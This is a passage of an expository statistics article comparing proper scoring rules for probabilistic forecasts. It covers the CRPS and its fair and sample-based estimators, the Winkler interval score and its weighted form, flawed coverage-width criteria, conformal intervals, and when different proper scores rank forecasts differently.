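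The CRPS's rate of change with respect to the outcome y is zero where F(y) = 0.5, so the score is lowest when the outcome equals the forecast's median, whereas the NLL is lowest at the peak of the density. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) illustrates the difference with a skewed forecast for a quantity that can't be negative. Its density peaks at 1.5 and its median is about 2.5. As the outcome approaches zero, where the density vanishes, the NLL rises steeply while the CRPS rises only gently.

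### Credit for being close

Because the CRPS measures distance, it rewards probability placed near the outcome as well as on it. In the hospital example from the previous section, where the count was 190, the forecast with mean 60 scored better on the NLL than the one with mean 80. The CRPS is about 113 beds for the first and 95 for the second, so the second scores better, as a hospital would have wanted. Gneiting and Raftery consider this sensitivity to distance particularly desirable for forecasts with several peaks, which can place a lot of probability close to the outcome even when the density at the outcome is low.

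The CRPS can also score forecasts that have no density. A rainfall forecast, for example, usually puts some probability on exactly zero, which appears as a jump in F. The spike trick from the previous section does not work here. If the reading is 20 °C, moving 1% of the probability onto exactly 20 °C shrinks every gap by 1%, so the CRPS falls by only 2%, from 0.467 to 0.458 °C.

### Leniency towards extreme misses

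The table's bottom rows show a drawback of the CRPS. For an observation of 30 °C, the t forecast scores better by 6.3 under the NLL, but the normal forecast scores slightly better under the CRPS. The t forecast gave temperatures above 30 °C a chance of about one in a thousand and the normal forecast about one in three million, but this difference hardly affects the CRPS.

This follows from the threshold form. Suppose one forecaster gives a chance of one in a thousand to temperatures above 30 °C, another says one in a million, and the temperature reaches 32 °C. Both have a squared error of nearly 1 at each threshold between 30 and 32 °C. At 30 °C their errors differ by only about 0.002, and if that difference holds up to 32 °C, the second forecaster's CRPS is higher by about 0.004 °C. Their logarithmic scores for the event "above 30 °C" would differ by 6.9.

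A good average CRPS is weak evidence that a model's tails are right, but the average is also less sensitive to outliers. A reading of 30 °C, which a faulty sensor could easily produce, scores about as much as eight ordinary days. It won't overturn a comparison over a thousand days unless the models' scores for that day are very different. Whether the weak evidence about tails matters more than the robustness to outliers depends on whether the extreme values in the data are errors or real events such as floods. Evaluators who care about floods can use the threshold-weighted CRPS, which gives more weight to high thresholds.

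### Units, scale and heavy tails

The CRPS has the units of the outcome, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error, because a single point has no spread to subtract. This allows a direct comparison between a model that outputs one number and a model that outputs a distribution. Gneiting's *Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables* (2004) makes this comparison for two-hour forecasts of wind speed near a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. In May 2003, repeating the current wind speed gave an average absolute error of 1.60 metres per second. Point forecasts from a standard time-series model were barely better, at 1.54. The same model's full distributions had a CRPS of 1.11.

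Most of that gain comes from forecasting a distribution instead of a single value. When the outcome follows a known normal distribution, forecasting the full distribution instead of only its median cuts the expected score by 29%, and here the reduction was 28%. Comparing one model's absolute error with another's CRPS therefore favours the probabilistic model even if their centres are equally good. Comparing the absolute errors of both models shows which has the better centre.

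Changing units multiplies every CRPS by the same factor, so the score of 1.99 °C becomes 3.58 °F and percentage differences between models stay the same. For the NLL, absolute differences stay the same instead. A nonlinear change such as taking logarithms of sales doesn't affect NLL rankings but can change CRPS rankings, because an error of 100 units at a large shop shrinks relative to the same error at a small one.

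Scale matters most when the evaluator averages CRPS over different series. A perfect normal forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.56 standard deviations, so a series measured in millions usually contributes far more to the average than one measured in dozens. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026) addresses this problem in monthly data from M4, a large forecasting competition, by dividing each method's CRPS by that of a benchmark. The scaled CRPS is another remedy. Even within one series, volatile periods count for more than calm ones.

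The outcome also needs a finite mean. If its true distribution has tails so heavy that the mean is infinite, as in some models of insurance losses, the irreducible part ∫ G(1 − G) dx is also infinite. Every forecast, including the true one, then has an infinite expected score. Gneiting and Raftery therefore call the CRPS proper for all distributions but strictly proper only for those with a finite mean.

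### Computing the score

The CRPS has a closed form for many standard distributions, as it does for the normal. Jordan and colleagues list about 30 families in their R package, including the t, gamma, log-normal and Poisson distributions and mixtures of normals.

Weather models and many neural networks produce only draws x₁, …, xₘ. The simplest approach treats the draws as the forecast, with probability 1/m on each, and puts them into the distance form:

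(1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

This plug-in estimate needs no smoothing, unlike the NLL. The double sum has m² terms, a million for 1,000 draws, but sorting the draws avoids it. If x₍₁₎ is the smallest draw and x₍ₘ₎ the largest, the same number is

(2/m²) Σ (x₍ᵢ₎ − y)(m·1{y < x₍ᵢ₎} − i + ½),

where 1{y < x₍ᵢ₎} is 1 if the draw exceeds the outcome and 0 otherwise. Sorting takes time proportional to m log m and the sum takes time proportional to m.

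### Why small samples score badly

The plug-in estimate is too high on average. Of the m² pairs in the double sum, m pair a draw with itself and have distance zero. The average distance between draws is therefore expected to be only (m − 1)/m times E|X − X′|, so the formula subtracts too little, by E|X − X′|/(2m) on average. For a perfect forecaster, the expected CRPS is half of E|X − X′|, so the expected estimate is 1 + 1/m times the true value. In the temperature example, the expected score rises from 1.13 to 1.24 °C with ten draws, and to 1.69 °C with two.

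This inflation is greater for smaller ensembles, so an ensemble of 50 perfect draws scores about 7% better than one of 10. The plug-in estimate also rewards overconfidence. Suppose the true standard deviation is 2 °C and a forecaster must submit ten draws from a normal distribution with the right mean. The expected score is then lowest when the forecaster uses a standard deviation of 1.65 °C, or 0.76 °C if only two draws are submitted. *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition* (2026) notes that practitioners often train with as few as two draws per case, where the plug-in estimate would strongly favour narrow forecasts.

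The remedy is to leave the m self-pairs out of the average and divide by m(m − 1):

(1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m(m − 1))) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

Ferro and colleagues proposed this correction, the fair CRPS, in 2008. Ferro's 2014 paper gave the general definition that a score for samples is fair if its expected value is lowest when the draws come from the true distribution. With two draws, the fair CRPS is zero if the outcome falls between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer draw. A forecaster with a far too wide distribution will often score zero, but receives a large penalty whenever both draws land on the same side of the outcome.

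The correction works for a forecast of any shape, as long as its mean is finite. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) derived a similar correction for the NLL of a normal distribution fitted to the draws, but it is unbiased only if the draws are normal. Without this correction, the NLL favours ensembles that are too wide, whereas the uncorrected CRPS favours ensembles that are too narrow. The two scores can therefore rank ensembles differently just because the ensembles are small.

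### When the fair version is the wrong choice

The fair score evaluates the distribution behind the draws, but sometimes the draws themselves matter more. The scoringrules library uses the plug-in estimate by default because people who act on a forecast have only the draws. *GenCast* (2023) also reports the plug-in estimate for its machine-learning weather model. The model's ensembles start from a fixed set of precomputed analyses, which are estimates of the current weather from a conventional system. A larger ensemble would have to reuse these analyses, and the fair score doesn't account for that. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) prefers fair scores so that ensembles of different sizes are comparable. Either choice is reasonable if a table uses it throughout.

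The fair score also fails to penalise a stray draw when all the others equal the outcome, however far away the stray draw is. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes the usual fix for training, an "almost fair" score that mixes in a little of the plug-in version.

A more serious problem arises when the draws are not independent. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, studied methods that correct each member of a weather ensemble using the average of all members. If the raw ensemble is already perfect, the right correction is to change nothing. But the correction Roberts derives to minimise the fair CRPS stretches the members' deviations from their average, which makes the forecast worse. When the predictable and unpredictable parts of the weather have equal variance, it stretches the deviations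 by 23% with ten members and more than doubles them with three.

Roberts found the same effect in a neural network whose members exchange information. A network that processed each member separately kept its forecasts reliable or improved them, whether it trained on three or nine members. Dividing by m(m − 1) only corrects for the size of an independent sample, so the safeguard has to come from the model's design.

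The same condition rules out the fair version for quantiles. Suppose a model reports the ten quantiles at levels 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 of the true temperature distribution. If they are treated as draws, the plug-in formula gives an expected score less than 1% too high, but the fair formula gives one 10% too low because it corrects for sampling error, which these evenly spread quantiles don't have.

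### Errors that more draws don't remove

Benchmarks of time-series models often approximate the CRPS by averaging its pinball form over a fixed grid of quantile levels. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* uses 99 levels, from 0.01 to 0.99, which makes the expected score of a perfect normal forecast about 1% too high. Nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, make it 9% too high. The score is too high because the grid leaves out the outer tails, where pinball losses are small. Drawing more samples makes the quantiles more precise but doesn't remove this error.

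Adachi, Fujisawa and Osborne (2025), in *Fixing the Pitfalls of Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation by Kernel Quadrature*, report that the quantile-based estimator in GluonTS, a widely used forecasting library, has such a bias and can rank models with similar CRPS values in the wrong order. In the temperature example, suppose two forecasts have the right mean but the wrong standard deviation, 1 °C for one and 3.3 °C for the other. Their exact expected scores are 1.220 and 1.217 °C, so the wide forecast is slightly better. On the nine-level grid they score 1.314 and 1.325 °C, which makes the narrow forecast appear better.

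Adachi and colleagues also find a bias in another popular estimator, which is based on probability-weighted moments. Whether this bias appears depends on the implementation. The version in the scoringrules documentation equals the fair CRPS exactly, so it is unbiased for independent draws, and sorting makes it fast to compute. There is therefore little reason to use a coarse grid of quantiles for a model that can produce independent draws.

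## What does the Winkler interval score reward and penalise?

The CRPS averages pinball losses over all quantile levels, so it needs the whole forecast. Winkler's interval score needs only two quantiles. For a central prediction interval from l to u at nominal level 1 − α, it is

IS(l, u, y) = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval).

The distance is zero if the outcome y falls inside the interval, l − y if it falls below and y − u if it falls above.

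In the temperature example, the 90% interval runs from 16.71 to 23.29 °C. Since α is 0.1, each degree outside the interval adds 20 °C to the score. A reading of 23 °C falls inside, so the score is just the width, 6.58 °C. A reading of 25 °C is 1.71 °C above the interval, so the score is 6.58 + 20 × 1.71 = 40.8 °C.

A correct forecast has an expected score of 8.25 °C, of which 6.58 °C is the width of the interval and 1.67 °C is the average penalty for misses. Centring the forecast one degree too high adds 1.07 °C to the expected score. If the mean is right, a standard deviation of 1 °C adds 4.28 °C and one of 4 °C adds 4.92 °C.

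The table compares the normal forecast with the heavier-tailed t forecast from the previous sections, at two nominal levels.

| Outcome | 90%, normal | 90%, t | 99%, normal | 99%, t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 6.6 °C | 6.0 °C | 10.3 °C | 13.0 °C |
| 25 °C | 40.8 °C | 45.7 °C | 10.3 °C | 13.0 °C |
| 30 °C | 140.8 °C | 145.7 °C | 980 °C | 711 °C |

With the same standard deviation, the t forecast has more probability near the centre and in the far tails than the normal forecast, so its 90% interval is narrower and its 99% interval is wider. At 30 °C, the normal forecast does slightly better on the 90% score, as it does on the CRPS, while the t forecast does much better on the 99% score, as it does on the NLL.

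The interval score is noisier at high confidence levels. A correct 99% interval misses the outcome once in a hundred forecasts on average, and each degree of a miss adds 200 °C to the score. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, scored a perfect normal forecast on 100,000 outcomes and measured how lopsided the scores were. The skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, was 1.9 for the CRPS, 5.5 for the interval score at 90% and 19.5 at 99%.

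### Why the penalty rate is 2/α

The interval score is a multiple of two pinball losses, one for each end of the interval:

IS(l, u, y) = (2/α) [ L(l, y) at level α/2 + L(u, y) at level 1 − α/2 ].

If the outcome is inside the interval, the first loss is (α/2)(y − l) and the second is (α/2)(u − y). They sum to (α/2)(u − l), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width. If the outcome is above u, the losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (1 − α/2)(y − u), which sum to (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u). Multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus the penalty, (2/α)(y − u). The case below l is symmetric.

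The constants in this identity are easy to get wrong. Corani and colleagues define the pinball loss with an extra factor of 2 but keep 2/α in front, so their identity gives twice the interval score. The slides *Point predictions and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2025) have α/2 where 2/α belongs. A quick way to check the constants is to try an outcome inside the interval, for which the result must equal the interval's width.

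Since the pinball loss is lowest at the true quantile, the best ends are the true quantiles at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. The same result follows from the trade-off between width and misses. Raising u by a small amount costs that amount every time and saves 2/α times as much whenever the outcome is above u. The expected score therefore changes at the rate

1 − (2/α) P(Y > u),

which is zero when P(Y > u) = α/2. At the 90% level, an extra tenth of a degree at the top costs 0.1 °C every day and saves up to 2 °C on each day above the upper end. This is worthwhile only if such days make up more than one in twenty.

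The penalty rate determines which interval is optimal. With a rate of k per degree, it is best to leave a probability of 1/k on each side, so a rate of 10 instead of 20 would leave 10% on each side and make the 80% interval optimal. Different rates above and below would give unequal tails. *Building Trees for Probabilistic Prediction via Scoring Rules* (Shashaani, Sürer and colleagues, 2024) uses a one-sided version for people who care only about an upper bound. The score is the bound plus 1/α times any excess of the outcome over it. The rate is 1/α because the whole α lies on one side.

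There also seems to be an error in the simulation of 95% intervals in the first section. For normal outcomes, the true 95% interval has an expected score of 1.19 times its width. Gneiting and Raftery's true-quantile intervals had an average width of 4.00, so they should score about 4.8, but the 2005 report gives 9.55. Its scores appear to be doubled. Halving them gives 4.8, 8.0 and 5.3, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

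Other scores also have the true quantiles as their optimum, because the pinball loss keeps the same optimum after a nondecreasing transformation. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, show that only the interval score and trivial variants of it meet two further modest requirements. The score should not change when the interval and the outcome shift by the same amount, as in a conversion from Celsius to kelvin, and it should treat misses above and below alike. This result holds within the family of weighted, transformed pinball losses, which includes essentially every suitable score.

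### Forecasts that tie

The interval score is proper but not strictly proper, because all forecasts with the same two quantiles get the same score. For example, a uniform distribution from 16.34 to 23.66 °C has the same 5% and 95% quantiles as the normal temperature forecast, so it always gets the same 90% interval score. Yet it assigns zero probability to temperatures outside that range, which occur on about one day in fifteen. Its NLL would be infinite on those days.

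Some papers, including *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026), nevertheless call the interval score strictly proper "for central prediction intervals". The claim is about the two reported endpoints, and it is true if the quantiles are unique. Statisticians usually call this property strict consistency, and call a quantity elicitable if some score is strictly consistent for it.

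With counts, the quantiles are often not unique. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example in which the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the nominal level is 80%:

| Interval | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 80% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 to 2 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 to 3 | 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

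All four are valid equal-tailed intervals, and the score can't give forecasters a reason to choose the shortest. Counts cause a worse problem for coverage tests, because even a perfect forecaster may be unable to hit the nominal level exactly. A test of exact coverage will then reject the forecast given enough data, although comparing average scores remains valid.

### Equal-tailed and shortest intervals

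The equal-tailed interval, which leaves the same probability on each side, has the best expected interval score. It is also the shortest interval with the required coverage if the distribution is symmetric with one peak, but not if it is skewed. Suppose the waiting time for a bus follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so that short waits are the most likely. The equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 30.0 minutes and has an expected score of 39.7. The interval from 0 to 23.0 minutes also covers 90% and is 22% shorter, but its expected score is worse, at 43.0, because all its misses are long waits and some are far above the upper limit.

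The difference can be much larger when the distribution has two peaks. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will probably be around 10 °C, but there is an 8% chance that a warm front raises it to around 30 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C in either case. The shortest 90% interval covers only the peak near 10 °C and is 4.6 °C wide. The equal-tailed interval extends into the second peak, running from 8.4 to 29.7 °C, mostly across temperatures that almost never occur. Its expected score is still lower, and therefore better, at 22.6 °C against 33.1 °C. Someone choosing a coat might prefer the short interval with a note about the front. A single interval can't express that, so a full distribution is the better forecast here.

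Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, for many classes of distributions, no other score rewards the shortest interval either. An example adapted from one of theirs shows why. Suppose a parcel service delivers 90% of parcels evenly over the first day and the rest between days 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 1. A second service delivers 90% evenly over the first two days and the rest between days 2 and 5, so its shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 2. If there is a tiny chance that the parcel went with the second service, the first day contains slightly less than 90% of the probability, and the shortest 90% interval jumps to the one from 0 to 2.

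A score that elicits the shortest interval would have to rate 0 to 1 better by some definite margin when the first service is certain. Expected scores are averages over the two services, so a sufficiently small chance of the second one can't reverse that ranking. But even that small chance changes the shortest interval, so no such score can exist.

The theorem doesn't cover mixtures of normal distributions, whose densities are positive everywhere, and Brehmer and Gneiting leave the question open in that case. They recommend equal-tailed intervals, partly because these are still equal-tailed after a change of scale. For example, exponentiating the ends of an equal-tailed interval for log sales gives the ends of one for sales.

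They also show that no score elicits "any interval with 90% coverage". If the interval's width is fixed in advance and the aim is to contain the outcome as often as possible, essentially the only score that works is a count of how often the interval does so.

### Reporting coverage and width separately

Many papers report coverage and average width in two columns. If one model covers 91% with intervals 7.0 wide and another covers 89% with intervals 6.3 wide, the two columns don't show which is better. Two models can also have the same coverage and average width but different interval scores. Ziegel's slides give results for six methods on bike-sharing data from Washington, D.C., with 2,178 test cases. Two neural networks both covered 90% of the outcomes with intervals 0.59 wide on average, but one had an interval score of 0.93 and the other 0.79. Subtracting the width leaves average penalties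 of 0.34 and 0.20. The penalty is 20 per unit of distance outside the interval, and one outcome in ten fell outside, so the first network's misses were on average about 0.17 outside the interval and the second's about 0.10.

However, a better interval score does not imply more accurate coverage. In the simulation from the first section, an ideal forecaster knows the mean μ and a climatological one doesn't. Suppose a third forecaster knows μ but understates the standard deviation by a fifth. Her 90% intervals cover only 81% of outcomes, while the climatological forecaster's cover exactly 90%. Yet her expected score is 4.39 and the climatological forecaster's is 5.83, where lower is better. She deserves the better score, because knowing μ improves her intervals more than her overconfidence worsens them. But a user who needs 90% coverage for legal or safety reasons could not detect the shortfall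 from the score alone.

It therefore makes sense to rank by the interval score and report coverage and width beside it. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* does this, using coverage to check that a better score didn't come from covering too little and width to show where the gain came from. The R package *conformalForecast* (2026) computes all three for each forecast horizon. *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2026) splits the score into width and miss penalty, which also shows how severe the misses are.

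### Improper combinations of coverage and width

Some researchers combine coverage and width in other ways, most simply in a loss equal to the width minus a fixed bonus for covering the outcome. Suppose the bonus is 5 °C. For a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the density is at most 0.199, so an extra degree of width adds at most 0.199 to the coverage and just under 1 °C to the expected bonus. Widening the interval therefore always increases the expected loss, and the best interval is a single point. With a standard deviation of 1 °C, the best interval extends 1.18 °C to either side. To minimise this loss, the forecaster should thus state an interval when she is fairly certain and a single point, as if she were completely certain, when she is less so. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, investigated this kind of paradox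 for Student's t distribution and proposed a different loss. The fixed bonus also explains the collapsing intervals in the first section, which are optimal under such a loss. The interval score avoids the collapse because its penalty grows with the distance between the outcome and the interval.

In machine learning, a common choice is the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which Khosravi and colleagues introduced around 2010. Let W be the average width divided by the range of the data, C the coverage and μ the nominal level. In the form given by *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (2025), the criterion is

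CWC = W if C ≥ μ, and W (1 + exp(η(μ − C))) if C < μ,

where η is a large constant, often 50. Lower is better.

Zero-width intervals cover no observations, but they get a perfect CWC of zero because W is zero. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019) adds a small constant to the width to prevent this.

A second defect is the criterion's jump at the nominal coverage level. For the first section's three recipes for 95% intervals, with η = 50 and without the common division by the range, the true quantiles get 4.00 and the fixed long-run interval gets 5.45. The recipe with the narrowest intervals covers 94.98%, which is 20 outcomes too few out of 100,000, and this raises its result from 3.79 to 7.62. The criterion therefore ranks intervals that collapse when uncertainty is greatest either first or last, depending on a negligible difference in coverage.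 A smoother penalty would remove the jump, but any criterion that uses only average coverage and average width can't account for where the misses occur.

Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, examined the CWC after Khosravi and co-authors had used it in a series of journal articles, including to tune models. The CWC remains in use, and *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) makes it the primary metric. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the Winkler score as a closer fit but modifies it to favour wider intervals when coverage falls well short. If forecasters expect a penalty for misses steeper than 2/α, they get the best expected score by reporting intervals that are too wide, so it is safer to use the ordinary Winkler score and report coverage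 beside it.

### What the score adds to a conformal guarantee

The simplest conformal method measures a model's absolute errors on data kept aside for calibration, takes roughly their 90% quantile, and extends each new interval that far above and below the prediction. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that the coverage guarantee holds for finite samples and any data distribution, as long as the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. But the guarantee is only about average coverage, and Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* that many conformal methods satisfy it with intervals of constant width.

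Suppose the temperature has a standard deviation of 1 °C on half of all days and 3 °C on the other half, and a model predicts the mean correctly. The constant-width method covers nearly all of the calm days and 80% of the changeable ones. An adaptive method that knows the standard deviation covers 90% of each.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
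| Constant width | 90% | 7.69 °C | 2.84 °C | 10.53 °C |
| Adaptive | 90% | 6.58 °C | 1.67 °C | 8.25 °C |

About half of the difference in score comes from width. The other half comes from misses that fall farther outside the interval, a distance that neither coverage nor average width measures.

Unlike coverage, the interval score penalises an outcome far outside the interval much more than a near miss. Cai, Haugh and Li (2026), in *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk*, use interval scores and backtests to evaluate conformal intervals for the daily gains and losses of investment portfolios under hypothetical market shocks. They warn that average coverage can be right while the intervals cover too little in extreme scenarios, where losses may be large and misses matter most.

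The Winkler score also penalises overly cautious intervals, which are wider than they need to be. In an experiment with 95% confidence intervals, *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) reports that a strict theoretical bound achieved full coverage but was so wide that it scored above 10. The best of the other valid methods scored 0.276.

The score also remains meaningful when the coverage guarantee fails. Time series often drift, so past errors are no longer representative, and *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) recommends proper scores in that situation. Some conformal methods respond to drift by occasionally returning the whole real line, which has an infinite score. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* therefore averages over finite intervals only and reports the share of infinite ones separately. This keeps the average finite, but a method can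 improve its average by giving infinite intervals on hard cases, because those cases are left out. Comparing methods only on cases where all of them gave finite intervals would be fairer.

Other checks test directly for uneven coverage. One measures the correlation between an interval's width and whether it contained the outcome, since coverage shouldn't depend on width. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) notes that constant-width intervals pass this check automatically, even when they cover particular groups badly.

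Allen and colleagues instead split the average interval score into three parts:

score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the score of the best constant interval. Discrimination is how much the information in the forecasts could improve on that score. Miscalibration is how much worse the forecasts score because they don't use that information correctly. To estimate these parts, the method recalibrates each interval, assuming that higher intervals go with higher outcomes, and compares the scores. It needs at least about 500 forecasts.

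Allen and colleagues applied this to eight methods, most of them conformal, on three datasets. Coverage was always close to 90%, but on data about school achievement, with 433 test cases, most methods scored worse than a constant interval. The forecasts were more useful on the larger bike-sharing and Facebook datasets, though every method still had some miscalibration. A small positive miscalibration value is weak evidence of a real fault, since even a perfect forecaster gets one in a finite sample. In the bike-sharing comparison above, the network with a conformal adjustment had the worse score, so the conformal guarantee did not make it the better forecaster.

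### From one interval to the CRPS

A single interval score ignores most of the distribution. The weighted interval score (WIS), now common in epidemic forecasting, combines several. Suppose a model reports a median m and K central intervals with levels 1 − α₁ to 1 − α_K. Bracher and colleagues define

WIS = [ ½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) ISₖ ] / (K + ½),

where ISₖ is the interval score at level 1 − αₖ.

The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor 2/αₖ and leaves the sum of two pinball losses for each interval. The term ½|y − m| is the pinball loss of the median, so the bracket contains 2K + 1 pinball losses. Dividing by K + ½ gives twice their average. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels between 0 and 1, so the WIS approaches it as evenly spaced levels become denser. With no intervals, the WIS is the absolute error of the median.

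The weights also reduce the penalties for misses. The score for a 98% interval on its own rises by 100 °C for each degree by which the observation misses the interval, but in the weighted sum each interval adds only 1 °C per degree. When the observation is far outside all the intervals, moving it one degree further away therefore adds exactly one degree to the WIS and nearly one degree to the CRPS.

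The COVID-19 Forecast Hub uses 11 intervals, at every 10% from 10% to 90%, plus 95% and 98%. Because these levels are denser in the tails, where pinball losses are small, a perfect normal forecast has an expected WIS about 11% below its CRPS. For the temperature forecast, a reading of 23 °C gives a WIS of 1.75 °C and a CRPS of 1.99 °C. The difference doesn't matter if every model reports the same levels, but one model's WIS can't be compared with another's CRPS. In the hospital example, the forecast with mean 60 has a WIS of 103.9 beds and the one with mean 80 has a WIS of 87.8, the same order as under the CRPS.

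The WIS splits into three parts: spread (the weighted sum of the interval widths), overprediction (the penalties for outcomes below the intervals) and underprediction (the penalties for outcomes above them). The absolute error of the median counts as overprediction if the outcome is below the median and as underprediction if it is above. For an outcome of 23 °C, about three quarters of the temperature forecast's WIS is underprediction and the rest is spread. Bracher and colleagues suggest plotting the parts for each model, which can show whether a bad score comes from wide intervals or from forecasts that are systematically too high or too low.

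Even a perfect forecaster has average penalties above zero. For a normal outcome, spread makes up 42% of the forecaster's expected WIS on the Hub's levels, and overprediction and underprediction make up 29% each. For skewed outcomes, the two penalties differ in size. In the bus example, the true 90% interval has an average penalty of 10 minutes for waits above it and 0.26 minutes for waits below it. Case counts in an epidemic are often skewed in the same direction, so a model with a larger penalty for underprediction than for overprediction isn't necessarily biased.

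## When must the three scores agree, and when can they prefer different forecasts?

The NLL, the CRPS and the interval score are all proper, so under each of them no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. An expected score is the average over unlimited data. On a finite test set, the three scores can rank forecasts differently by chance alone.

### Where agreement is guaranteed

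Real models never match the true distribution, so it is of limited use to know that all three scores rank it best. A stronger result covers forecasters who fall short only because they lack information. A forecast is ideal if it is the correct distribution of the outcome given everything the forecaster knows. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that an ideal forecaster who knows everything another ideal forecaster knows, and more, has an expected score at least as good under every proper rule.

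The proof conditions on everything the better-informed forecaster knows on a given day. Given that knowledge, the outcome follows exactly the distribution she states. Because the score is proper, whatever distribution the other forecaster states can't have a better expected score than hers. This holds on every day, so it also holds on average.

In the simulation from the first section, for example, the ideal forecaster, who knows the mean μ, has a lower expected score than the climatological forecaster, who doesn't, under all three rules. Their expected scores are 1.42 and 1.77 under the NLL, 0.56 and 0.80 under the CRPS, and 4.13 and 5.83 under the interval score at 90%.

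Under the NLL and the CRPS, the two forecasters tie only if the extra information never changes the distribution. Under the interval score, they also tie if the information changes the distribution but not the two quantiles. Holzmann and Eulert give an example with a single quantile, which extends to intervals. Suppose a coin toss decides whether tomorrow's temperature comes from the usual normal distribution or from the uniform distribution with the same 5% and 95% quantiles. A forecaster who has seen the coin gains about 0.05 in NLL and 0.004 °C in CRPS over one who hasn't. But both state the same 90% interval, so their interval scores are always equal.

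When forecasts are normal with the right spread, all three scores also prefer the one with the smaller bias. In the temperature example, increasing the bias from one degree to two raises the excess from 0.125 to 0.50 under the NLL, from 0.14 to 0.54 °C under the CRPS and from 1.07 to 4.65 °C under the 90% interval score. The direction of the bias makes no difference.

For skewed outcomes, the direction of an error can matter. One example is the bus whose waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes. Shifting the whole forecast by one minute in either direction gives a CRPS excess of 0.048 minutes. The NLL excess is 0.1 if the forecast is a minute too early, but infinite if it is a minute too late, because the late forecast gives no density to waits of less than a minute and some buses arrive that soon. The excess in the 90% interval score is also smaller for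 the early forecast, but only slightly, at 0.79 minutes compared with 0.97.

### Patton's result

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2020) shows that all proper scores rank forecasts the same way if the forecasters' information is nested, their models are correct and their parameters contain no estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, two proper scores can rank the forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. In practice, models have the wrong form or imprecisely estimated parameters, and the forecasters' information is rarely nested.

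One of Patton's simulations uses artificial stock returns with changing volatility and a long left tail. One forecaster assumes a normal distribution and estimates only its variance, from the last 100 returns. Another uses those 100 returns as the forecast distribution, which captures the skew but is noisier. Over 10,000 forecasts, the normal distribution has the better CRPS when both tails count equally, but the other forecast does better when the CRPS gives more weight to low thresholds. So when one model is wrong and the other is imprecise, even two versions of the same score can rank them differently.

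The scores can disagree even about two ideal forecasts, each of which is the correct distribution given what its forecaster knows. Suppose the temperature has a standard deviation of 1 °C on calm days and 3 °C on changeable days, the two kinds of day are equally common, and the mean varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C. Anna knows each day's mean but not whether the day is calm or changeable, so she states an equal mixture of the two normal distributions. Ben knows what kind of day it is but not its mean, so he centres his forecast on the long-run average and states a standard deviation of 1.28 °C on calm days and 3.10 °C on changeable ones. The table shows their excess scores relative to a forecaster who knows both the mean and the kind of day.

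| Score | Anna (knows the mean) | Ben (knows the spread) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.186 | 0.141 | Ben |
| CRPS | 0.067 °C | 0.109 °C | Anna |
| Interval score, 50% | 0.30 °C | 0.49 °C | Anna |
| Interval score, 90% | 2.28 °C | 0.80 °C | Ben |

On a calm day, Anna gives temperatures near the mean only two thirds of the density they should have. The NLL penalises that ratio, however few degrees are involved. She does better than Ben on the CRPS, which is measured in degrees, because the middle of her forecast is only slightly too spread out, while his is often centred in the wrong place. But her 90% intervals are more than twice as wide as they should be on calm days, which accounts for most of her excess interval score at that level. On changeable days they are somewhat too narrow.

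Patton found something similar for quantiles of simulated stock returns, comparing a forecaster who knows the mean with one who knows the volatility. At the 5% quantile, the forecaster who knew the volatility did better under every loss Patton tried. At the 25% quantile, the better forecaster depended on the loss, and the ranking switched at a loss close to the ordinary pinball loss.

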